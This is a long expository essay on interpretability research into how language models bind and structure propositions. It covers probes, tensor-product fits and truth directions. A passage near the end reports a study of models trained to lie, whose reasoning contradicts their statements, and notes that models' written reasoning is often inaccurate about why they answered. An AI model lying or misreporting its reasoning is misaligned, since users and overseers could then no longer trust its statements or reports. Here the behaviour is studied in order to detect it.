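d(z₁, z₂) = z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z₂

The researchers fitted the concept probes only to simple template sentences. They then tested the whole procedure on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each fact. "Overlap" in the table is the number of facts found in both the text and the output, divided by the number found in either. One wrong pairing out of six gives an overlap of 5/7, or about 0.71, and pairing at random gives about 0.33.

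| Text | All six facts right, asking the model | All six facts right, probes | Overlap, asking the model | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
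| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The first three rows show that the binding code still works when the style changes and, to some extent, when the language changes. Some of the errors come from the concept probes, since the probe for food found the right set of foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories. Overlap on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33 when a random subspace replaced the binding subspace, so identifying the concepts was not enough to recover who did what to whom.

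In the last four rows, the probes matched the text more closely than the model's answers did. The instruction result is easier to explain, because a model that has to give the opposite of the right answer may first need to work out the right one. The training result is more surprising but less clear-cut, because the probes recovered all six facts only 9% of the time, though they usually recovered most of them. The researchers also tested texts that contradict stereotypes about gender and jobs. Both the probes and the answers were less accurate on these texts, but the probes were less biased, which suggests that some bias affects the binding itself and some enters later. In the same setting, Dai and colleagues' grid method identified the right person 94% of the time when the text went against the stereotype and 95% when it agreed.

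The propositional probes also make errors when facts appear in a different order from the people they describe. After introducing Alice and Bob, one text continued "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France." The probes got both facts right in 44% of such texts. Choosing each person's country independently at random would succeed in 25%, and matching people to countries by order would always fail, so the subspace seems to combine order with the actual relation. Requiring the probes to assign each person a different country raised the figure to 76%. With three people, the measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, although swaps in the same subspace still worked.

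The researchers also supply the probes' predicates. In these texts, a job can only be someone's job, so once a probe pairs "nurse" with "Greg", the predicate WorksAs follows automatically. The method recovers which arguments belong together but assumes the relation between them.

### Pointers or shortcuts?

Implementationalists can find much here to support their view. A transformer that represents Greg as a nurse has a vector for "Greg" and another for "nurse", and links them by a tag that works for any name and any job. This differs from a tensor product, which Fodor and McLaughlin objected does not contain its parts. A computer links records through addresses in a similar way to the transformer. On this reading, errors in the middle of long lists are failures of memory.

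In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on patterns of arbitrary tokens to study where such mechanisms come from. After an example of the form ABB, the network had to complete a new pair by repeating its second token, and after ABA by repeating its first. Li and Webb then replaced the average code for one role with the average code for the other and measured how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. The rate was near 0% after training on 200 examples and 100% after training on 100,000 or more. It was also high in transformers without some of their usual features, and even in networks without attention. In a separate task that paired entities with attributes, training on varied data also led to binding tags. These results begin to explain why learning should reliably produce the right wiring,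 a question Chalmers left open in 1993.

Critics can use the same study. When each token appeared in only one role during training, the networks did almost perfectly on similar test examples, yet swapping the roles had almost no effect. The networks had learned which role each token fills. With a small vocabulary, they also failed when Li and Webb reversed those roles. On this view, a network uses symbols only when the data rule out something easier. Critics can add that the network has separate vectors for "Greg" and "nurse" because its input is already a row of words, and that a tag for order of mention, which appears even when the things mentioned are unrelated, is a poor substitute for a predicate.

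The errors suggest something between no binding and an exact system of addresses. A model with no binding would not change its answers so precisely when researchers swap tags, but exact addresses would not explain why the model confuses the tenth item mainly with the ninth and eleventh. Limitivists expect similar codes to be confused in this way, though here the codes are similar in list position, not meaning.

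Most of these texts are also flat lists of facts, each about a person or an object. "Ana doubts that Greg is a nurse" is harder, because Ana's doubt is about a whole fact. A tag that links "Greg" to "nurse" gives the model no obvious way to assign that fact a role of its own.

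## Testing for the structure of a whole sentence

In "Ana doubts that Greg is a nurse", one clause is inside another, and linguists usually draw such a structure as a tree. A common kind, the dependency tree, links each word to the word it depends on, so in "cats chase dogs" both nouns are linked to the verb. Researchers first tried to read these trees from the vectors for the words. More recently, they have rebuilt a network's vectors from the parts of a sentence and checked whether the network still works with the rebuilt vectors.

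### Distances in a tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, measured the distance between two words by counting the links between them in the tree. "Cats" is one link from "chase" and two from "dogs". They looked for a matrix B, the same for every sentence, that reproduces these counts as squared distances between vectors:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

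Here hᵢ is the network's vector for word i. Suppose cats is (1, 0, 5), chase is (0, 0, 2) and dogs is (0, 1, 9). The squared distances are 10 between cats and chase, 50 between chase and dogs, and 18 between cats and dogs, which do not match the tree. If B keeps only the first two numbers of each vector, the squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, which match the tree.

The distances must be squared because, with ordinary distances, a verb with three dependents would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of them, which is impossible. Squaring allows each link to be a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the number of links on the path between them.

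In the larger version of BERT, trees built from these distances contained about 82% of the correct links in English newspaper sentences. Linking each word to the next one gives 49%, and the same probe on a network with random weights reached about 60%. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested two kinds of probe on "Jabberwocky" sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. The probes did worse on every model, and for one kind of probe, BERT's lead over the baselines shrank by 53%. The probes had evidently relied in part on which words tend to go together.

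Even a perfect score would not show who is chasing whom, because "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" have the same three distances. McCoy and colleagues also object that any method that reads information out of a vector may be finding only a small part of a vector that is mostly organised in some other way.

### Rebuilding a vector from its parts

Their own method, DISCOVER, predicts the whole vector. It tests whether a network's activations are tensor products, up to a fixed linear transformation:

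1. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. They fit a vector f for each filler, a vector r for each role, a matrix W and a constant vector b, to make the squared error of this approximation as small as possible:

 activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

3. For new inputs, they put the approximations into the network in place of its own activations and count how often its output is still entirely correct.

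The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, the grid of multiplied numbers in the "cats chase dogs" example, and W turns the sum of the grids into a vector of the right length. The fit uses only the network's activations. If the network still gives the same answers when the fitted vectors replace those activations, that is a finding, because the researchers didn't train the fit to preserve the answers.

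The first networks were small and worked on lists of up to six letters. Some copied the list, some reversed it, and some interleaved letters from its two ends, turning QMZVR into QRMVZ. The fillers were the letters, but there were several reasonable ways to define the roles. For the list QMZC they are:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
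| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of each of four kinds of network on each task. One kind was a transformer with a bottleneck that encoded the whole list in a single vector. With bidirectional roles, the approximations worked in all twelve combinations of task and network. Average accuracy was 97.3% in one combination and above 99% in the other eleven.

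Left-to-right roles generally suited the networks that copied lists, and right-to-left roles suited those that reversed them, as one would expect. The neighbour scheme always did worse than the bidirectional one, even though it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 21, so a good fit depends on more than the number of adjustable parameters. The bag of words did badly on all three tasks, but it did fairly well on networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order makes no difference.

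A tensor product is also much more constrained than the networks. With left-to-right roles, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. A neural network's design doesn't force its vectors to satisfy such equations.

### One vector for a sentence

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, but the full stop is the first token whose vector can reflect the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested whether the full stop's vector contains the sentence before it in seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained a separate network, here called a reader, to reconstruct the text word for word from that one vector.

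The reader was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was usually right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and usually more than half the time for longer sentences with subordinate clauses or passives. Denning and colleagues had found that who did what has little effect on how similar such vectors are overall, but the vectors evidently still contain that information.

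The researchers then gave the reader tensor products in place of the real vectors. With the roles subject, verb and object, it reconstructed every simple sentence. For the longer sentences, they compared bidirectional roles, which are based on word order, with syntactic ones, such as "adjective of the main verb's subject". The bidirectional roles fitted clearly better. They still did when the researchers trained new readers to produce a parse of the sentence instead of its words, so the reader's task does not seem to explain the result. At the full stop, these models seem to represent a sentence more as words in numbered positions than as a tree.

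### Replacing the input to GPT-OSS

The reader is not part of the language model, so its success does not show that the model uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a much larger experiment on one model, GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and let the model itself produce the answers. They chose six tasks, shown here with simplified examples:

| Task | Input | Correct output |
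|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | A function that puts Q at the front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passives | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spies who helped the poet left. | The spies who help the poet leave. |
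| Questions | The spy who will help the poet can leave. | Can the spy who will help the poet leave? |

At all 25 layers, they replaced the vector of every token that varied from one problem to the next. They did not change the vectors for the fixed instructions and worked examples.

The most successful roles were specific to the task, and each paired a word's place in the sentence with the place of the token whose vector records it. Each token's vector contains the token itself and all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" contains "spy" in a role that means "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". The pairing lets a word affect each later word differently. In "the tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" should affect "poet" more than it affects "spy".

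With these roles, GPT-OSS was almost as accurate using the replacement vectors as using its own. Its normal accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other tasks, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Roles based on word order worked nearly as well on the three language tasks. Schemes in which each vector held only its own word generally did worse, so the model seems to rely on the traces of earlier words.

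### Moving an adjective

McCoy and colleagues also edited the networks' own activations. Using the vectors from their fits, they subtracted the grid for one part and added the grid for another. To replace "spy" with "astronaut" in GPT-OSS, they changed the vectors of "spy" and every later token, at every layer, because all of them should contain a trace of "spy".

They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some examples:

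| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in a sum, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 98% |
| Replace a letter in a list in computer code | 99% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 98% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89% |
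| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 96% |

Moving a relative clause is the most demanding of these because it involves several words at once and can require changing a verb from singular to plural. Most of the kinds listed here did better than average, so some of the others must have done noticeably worse.

These edits are stronger evidence than the swaps in alignment search, which chooses its dimensions by their effect on the output. DISCOVER learns only to reproduce activations, so an edit's effect on the output tests a prediction that DISCOVER was not trained to meet.

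The researchers also tried editing only the vector at the word itself, leaving its traces at other tokens unchanged. This worked almost as well as editing both when replacing a word, but much worse when moving one. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself, and to spread information about its place in the sentence structure over the tokens that follow.

Moving an adjective might still amount to no more than renumbering the words. To check, the researchers paired edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in grammar:

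- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both changes move "popular" from fifth place to eighth. If the edits only changed word positions, the vector that makes one change should make the other equally well. In this pair, each vector worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The contrast was weaker for some sentences with relative clauses, where mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time, but matched edits always did better. Most of what a full stop preserves may be word order, but GPT-OSS must also use other information to transform a sentence.

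### Combinations left out of the fit

None of this rules out the proposal that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected, in which cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have unrelated vectors. A tensor product can reproduce such a code, because if every pair of word and role has its own number in the grid, as on the lamp panels, the matrix W can give each pair any vector. Edits would work too, because subtracting one stored vector and adding another doesn't require the two to be related.

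Only pairs that the fit has never seen can distinguish the two kinds of code. If the network combines a code for cats with a code for subject, the fit can learn both from other sentences and use them to predict the vector for cats as subject. It can't do this if each pair has an unrelated vector.

McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out of the data for the fit. In the letter lists, for example, A never came first, C never third and D never fourth. They then tested the fit on lists such as AMCDQW, which contains all three missing pairs. They compared the results with a generous estimate of what is possible without reusable parts. Suppose the fit places M, Q and W correctly and even reveals which letters are left over, but not where they go. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to put A, C and D into the three empty places, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With n missing pairs, the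 chance is

1 / n!

where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. It falls to 1 in 24 for four missing pairs and 1 in 120 for five.

To check that the test measures what it should, they built two networks with known codes. One encoded lists as tensor products, and the other used a random vector for each pair. Both could copy lists almost perfectly, and the ordinary fit worked on both. When pairs were left out of the fit, it still worked on the first network but failed completely on the second.

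Most of the trained networks behaved like the first. Among the letter networks, average accuracy with several missing pairs was well above the baseline for all except the ordinary transformer trained to interleave, though some copies varied widely. For full stops, the fit was better than the baseline in all seven language models, except sometimes at the first layer. In GPT-OSS, the fit was better than the baseline on every task except arithmetic.

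This result depends heavily on a penalty the researchers added to push the fit to use fewer dimensions for its filler and role vectors, because a fit with plenty of dimensions can store each pair separately. In three language models, accuracy on full stops with five missing pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. Even so, a penalty cannot supply the missing vectors if the network has no rule for them, as the network with random vectors showed. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength using one set of missing pairs and, for the letter lists, noun lists and GPT-OSS, reported results on other sets.

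The arithmetic results are harder to explain. With two missing pairs, the penalty raised accuracy only from 8% to 43% in the data used to choose it, still below the 50% expected from guessing. There are only ten digits, and the researchers kept three out of each position, so there may have been too little data for a good fit. GPT-OSS may also have separate codes for particular numbers in particular positions.

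### Deriving a probe without training one

If activations are tensor products, it should be possible to calculate a probe instead of fitting one to labels. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, did this in three steps. They undo the matrix W to recover the grid, unbind the role of interest, and compare the result with each filler's vector. Since every step is linear, the three combine into one set of weights:

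W_probe = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

Here W⁺ approximately undoes W, u is the unbinding vector for the role, I is the identity matrix, and the rows of F are the filler vectors. The probe's constant term is −W_probe b. The worked example has no W to undo. Unbinding the subject of "cats chase dogs" with (0.5, 0.5) gives (1, 2). The dot product of (1, 2) with each filler, divided by that filler's length, is 2.24 for cats and 1.58 for dogs, so the probe outputs "cats".

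They compared calculated probes with trained ones on recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers, and on models that turn sentences into vectors:

| Network | Property | Trained probe | Calculated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, reversing | First number | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| LSTM, reversing | First number | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| LSTM, copying | Fifth number | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
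| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The calculated probes mostly had difficulty in the same places as the trained ones. In the GRU, neither kind of probe could reliably read the first number, yet the network reversed the lists perfectly, and still did so 99.96% of the time when a tensor product replaced its vector. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the network has and uses.

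The same reasoning explains why analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" sometimes work by addition. For lists of three numbers, Zhang and McCoy give this example:

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

The 3 and the 0 cancel, leaving a change from 1 to 5 in second place. In the trained list networks, the vector calculated this way was closest to the right list 99.2% of the time.

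However, analogies of this kind do not by themselves favour tensor products, because the cancellation needs only a sum of parts. It would work equally well if "5 in second place" had its own separate vector. The test with missing pairs again distinguishes the two accounts. When Zhang and McCoy left one number out of each position, the approximations still gave the right output for 94% of lists containing a missing pair.

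### What the experimenter supplies

DISCOVER tests a structure that the researchers propose, using roles they supply, and does not find one itself. For GPT-OSS, they wrote a program for each task that labels every token with its position. A successful fit does not show that the network makes every distinction in the proposed structure. For example, bidirectional roles would fit a network that counts only from the left, because the fit could give the same vector to all roles with the same left-hand position. The researchers could have looked for the smallest set of roles that still works, but they did not, because they wanted to know whether networks use tensor products at all. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles.

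The tests also use a narrow range of text. The longer sentences come from a small artificial grammar, and the tests with missing pairs mostly use a single template for each task. There is a good reason to use a single template, because in varied sentences the subject of one can occupy the same position as another kind of noun in the next, which might reveal the missing code indirectly. But the best evidence for reusable parts therefore comes from the least natural language. A short conventional program could also solve all six GPT-OSS tasks, and finding the same structure in a model interpreting a joke or a vague request would be more surprising.

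The roles are also flat. Some of the test sentences have embedded clauses, as in "Ana doubts that Greg is a nurse", where "Greg" could have the role "subject of the embedded clause". Such roles record where each word belongs, but they do not make "Greg is a nurse" a unit that can itself fill a role. Smolensky's scheme allows whole structures to fill roles, but these experiments did not test for this.

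McCoy and colleagues say they describe the finished representation, not how the network makes it. They compare this to studying the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow. A transformer has no component designed to compute tensor products, so the formula still leaves unexplained how the network produces a representation that fits it.

### Approximately symbolic

McCoy and colleagues think the results fit limitivism best, since the approximations and edits usually work but not always. Their most interesting argument comes from the full stops. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, the reader, which had trained only on real vectors, reconstructed 71% of the longer sentences from real vectors and 96% from the tensor products. They infer that the real vectors follow the structure imperfectly, and that the reader did better with the tensor products because it had learned to rely on that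 structure and they gave it a clean version.

The higher score shows that the reader had learned a code close enough to a tensor product to use one immediately, which would be surprising if the real vectors were organised differently. It does not show that the real vector contains everything the reader needs. The researchers calculate each tensor product from the correct words in the correct positions, so the tensor product includes any word the real vector may have lost.

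An implementationalist could accept all of this and describe the imperfection as noise. On this view, a full stop's vector would contain an exact symbol structure mixed with unrelated information, because the vector also has to help predict the next word. The failed edits might reflect errors in the fit. An eliminativist could reply that the tasks were already symbolic, so a network that solves them will look symbolic to anyone who measures only that. The edits count against this reply, because if the symbolic description were only a loose summary of the process, researchers should not be able to use it to move a relative clause and get the right verb ending.

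Limitivism is more specific than the view that the implementation is imperfect, because it predicts that errors should increase with crowding and involve mostly similar items. McCoy and colleagues leave the nature of the deviations to future work and say they may be only noise, so the choice between the two views remains open.

### Compositional codes, uncompositional behaviour

These results are consistent with the failures of the networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject. In the tests with missing pairs, the researchers removed pairs from the data used for the fit, but the network had trained on those pairs. The tests therefore show that the codes for familiar combinations follow a rule, but not that the network applies the rule to combinations absent from its training data.

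Suppose training gives a network the right grids for cats as subject, cats as object and dogs as subject, but its training data never includes dogs as object. A researcher can calculate the missing grid by recovering the vector for dogs from the grid for dogs as subject, recovering the vector for the object role from the grid for cats as object, and multiplying the two. The network may have no mechanism for this calculation. If so, its code for dogs as object could be anything, as could the vector for "queen" in the word2vec example. But word2vec is a simple table of vectors, and McCoy and colleagues have not tested whether the explanation holds for transformers.

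Researchers could investigate this by inserting the calculated code for dogs as object into the network. If the network then answered correctly, its later layers could use the combination, and the fault would lie in producing it. If the answer was still wrong, the later layers would also have failed to generalise. Either way, a language of thought in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense needs both a regular set of codes and processes that create and use new combinations as readily as old ones.

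### Not, and, or

Logical operators are a good place to look for such processes, because "not" has to work on anything it applies to. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained small networks on 800,000 formulas such as "not a, and (b or c)". The networks had to give truth values that make each formula true, such as a false and b true. All of them were right on at least 87% of ordinary test formulas. A complete assignment chosen at random would be right half the time on average, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

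The researchers then rewrote the training data so that certain operators never applied to certain others. Most of these gaps caused little trouble. But when "not" had never applied to "or", for example, a standard transformer failed on even the simplest formulas with that combination, although it had seen both operators many times. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that it had to learn a separate negation for each operator, which is the logical counterpart of "John-as-lover". Building the formulas' tree structure into the network helped in two of three cases, but performance still lagged. The networks had fewer than two million parameters, and the experiment tested their answers, not their activations, so it does not show how a large language model represents "not".

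The syllogisms in GPT-OSS come closer to answering that question but do not settle it. The fit treats "all", "some" and "no" as fillers of a quantifier role in each premise, and GPT-OSS does nearly as well with the approximations as without them. The model therefore represents which quantifier belongs to which premise. An ordered list of words would also contain that information, and the result does not show whether "no" has the same effect on every premise.

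Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared language models with people who were learning invented words from examples. A "wudsy" object, for instance, might be one that is blue or small but not both. The best earlier models of human performance were Bayesian language-of-thought models, which start with a set of logical operators and search for rules built from them. Across four experiments, language models fitted the human data at least as well as the Bayesian models did, but made different predictions about which rules a learner would infer. Loo and colleagues conclude that the language models are unlikely to be just implementations of the Bayesian models. That seems right, but it rules out only those Bayesian models. A network with different operators, or a different way of searching for rules, could produce the same behaviour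 and still reason with sentence-like representations.

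## What it shows to read out a proposition or a belief

The experiments so far looked for the parts of a sentence and for what holds them together. Researchers have also tried to read whole propositions from networks, such as that Paris is in France, and some describe the results as beliefs. Success would not by itself show that the network contains something like a sentence, because a state can have propositional content, meaning that it represents something as being so, without having the form of a sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a thermostat that represents the temperature as being 60 degrees. We need a sentence to report this, but the state itself may be the bend of a metal strip, with no part for "temperature" or "60".

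### Sixteen facts in 68 connections

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a network that stores facts although no single part of it stores a particular fact. It has 16 input units (eight for an animal and eight for a property), four middle units and one output unit. They trained it on ten true statements, such as "dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, although neither was in its training data.

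In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate states. Someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. One belief can also lead to a conclusion while others play no part. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. A butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on that train. Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion. But in the network, each answer depends on many of the same 68 connections, so Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which stored facts had played a role. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

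They also trained another network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and they found no single part that held the new fact. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on identical facts usually end up with different weights too, unless they start from the same ones.

A critic could reply that the belief is a pattern of activation, since "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern in the four middle units. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. The network's disposition to produce the pattern lasts, but it depends on the same weights as every other disposition, so it cannot act separately. They conceded that finding a hidden code with a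 separate state for each fact would seriously undermine their argument. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects instead that failing to find beliefs in a network would not show that there are none, just as the absence of tables from quantum physics does not show that there are no tables.

Chalmers suggests that a network's activations hold its current judgements and its weights hold its standing beliefs. For current judgements, the question about Clouseau now has a clear meaning. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors for Alice's country, the model's answer about Alice changed and its answer about Bob did not, so each answer relied on one recorded fact and not the other. But those facts came from the text the model was reading rather than from its weights.

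The evidence for separate beliefs in the weights is more mixed. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if a single belief had changed. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed how the model continues text about the tower, rather than a fact that it can also use when the text starts with Rome.

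Finding separate beliefs in a network would not settle whether its representations are sentence-like. A network with one unit for each fact could gain and lose beliefs one at a time without having representations built from reusable parts, as sentences are.

### A direction for truth

In the 1990 network, the output unit takes a weighted sum of the four middle units, so the middle layer must have a direction that separates true statements from false ones, even though the network has no discrete beliefs. A truth direction is more informative in a language model, because language models are not trained to label statements as true or false.

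*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a language model might develop a linear encoding of truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so telling true from false helps a model predict the text that follows. A one-layer transformer trained on data with this property learned individual facts within a few training steps and developed a linear separation of true from false much later.

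Researchers usually fit truth probes by difference of means or logistic regression, then test them on statements about other topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the probes of Marks and Tegmark could have relied on wording. It trained a classifier that saw only the words on statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The classifier's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, whereas the original probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two Llama 2 models. Both methods did much worse when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. The word classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because numbers that make one kind of statement true make the other false. The probe was right 55% of the time in the larger model but only 7% in the smaller one, where its direction evidently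 followed something other than truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that two earlier methods failed to generalise in basic ways. One used a non-linear probe trained on statements without negation. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated statements (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

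Their other objection is harder to answer with better data. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is well settled, and these are usually also easy to check online and widely believed. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth. The other method they tested avoids labels by looking for a code that treats a statement and its negation consistently, but many properties other than truth meet that condition, such as being true in the Sherlock Holmes stories.

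The choice of layer explains the failure on negation fairly well. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of that kind. But when tested on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same type of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

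This is what we would expect if the early layers record only whether the city and country belong together. A statement is true if they belong together or it contains "not", but not both. This relation is exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute on its own. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a statement is negated accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that works for statements with and without "not" accounted for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had suggested that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, and it evidently depends on the layer too.

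Even the later direction does not work in every case. A probe trained to judge statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same task with five cities, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on five cities scored 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. For simple facts about cities, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular in many layers.

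### From truth to belief

Suppose a probe did find truth and nothing else. We would still need a reason to call what it reads the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy. The readings are mostly right where we would expect the model to know the answer.
2. Coherence. The readings are consistent with one another, cover logical combinations of statements, and do not change with rephrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
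3. Uniformity. The same way of reading works for every subject. If a direction means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, it fails.
4. Use. The model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

Truth directions best meet the accuracy criterion. The results on counting and "smaller than" are evidence against coherence and uniformity, at least in the models tested. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's activations so that it treated a true statement as false, but Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that philosophers still regard the evidence for use as unclear.

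None of the four standards requires sentence form, and a model could in principle meet all of them without building statements from reusable parts. Coherence across logical combinations comes closest to being evidence of structure. If a model gave the right reading for every new combination of "not", "and" and "or", reusable parts would be one good explanation, but the standard covers only the readings, not how the model produces them.

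Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial, and reason from it consistently, without believing it. Acceptance depends on what is at stake and changes with the setting, whereas belief depends on the evidence. To tell them apart, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see how the system behaves. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on belief should start from behaviour in many settings. That seems right, and it suggests a better use for probes. Researchers could record probe readings in the same settings and check whether they change with the evidence or with the stakes.

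Lying provides a practical test because a liar's belief and statement differ. *Did You Lie?* evaluated four lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. When researchers only told models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. When models had been trained to lie, every detector based on activations performed much worse. Training may have changed what the models represented as true, or only where they represented it, and we can't tell which from this result alone.

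### A log of thoughts

Belief is only one attitude that a system can take towards a proposition. An AI system might believe that a war has broken out, want this to be true or merely suppose it, and it would behave very differently in each case. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to find both the propositions and the attitudes. Its central challenge is thought logging, building a system that keeps a running list of another system's attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. The log would therefore have to include only active or important attitudes.

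Chalmers assesses how far current methods could support such a log. Probes can find propositions, and interventions can show that the network uses them. When researchers changed the activations of the model trained on Othello games so that a probe classified a black stone as white, the model produced moves that suited a white stone. But each probe covers one proposition that a researcher has thought of in advance, and training it requires knowing whether that proposition is true. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals. The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues can cover many propositions because they assemble facts from names, jobs and countries, but the types of fact are still fixed.

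The alternatives to probes have other weaknesses. Sparse autoencoders can find latents that nobody was looking for, but these mostly represent concepts rather than whole propositions. The latents for "kill" and "humans" would both be active whether the thought was to kill humans or not to kill them. Even a latent for sycophancy may indicate only that the model is being sycophantic, which it can be without having the concept of sycophancy. A model's written reasoning is in sentences and may include goals, but it is often incomplete and inaccurate about why the model gave its answer.

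There may also be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies an argument from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who held that different sets of attitudes can fit all of someone's behaviour equally well. A man who carries an umbrella may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe it will be sunny and want shade. Observing more of his behaviour would usually rule out one of these interpretations, but Quine and Davidson thought that some choices between interpretations would always remain. If they are right, the log would partly reflect the interpreter's decisions.

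Access to a network's activations narrows the choice of log, because two logs that predict the same behaviour may predict different effects of an intervention. But if every true statement that anyone has tested is also widely believed, and every false one is not, interventions built from those statements will not distinguish truth from being widely believed either.

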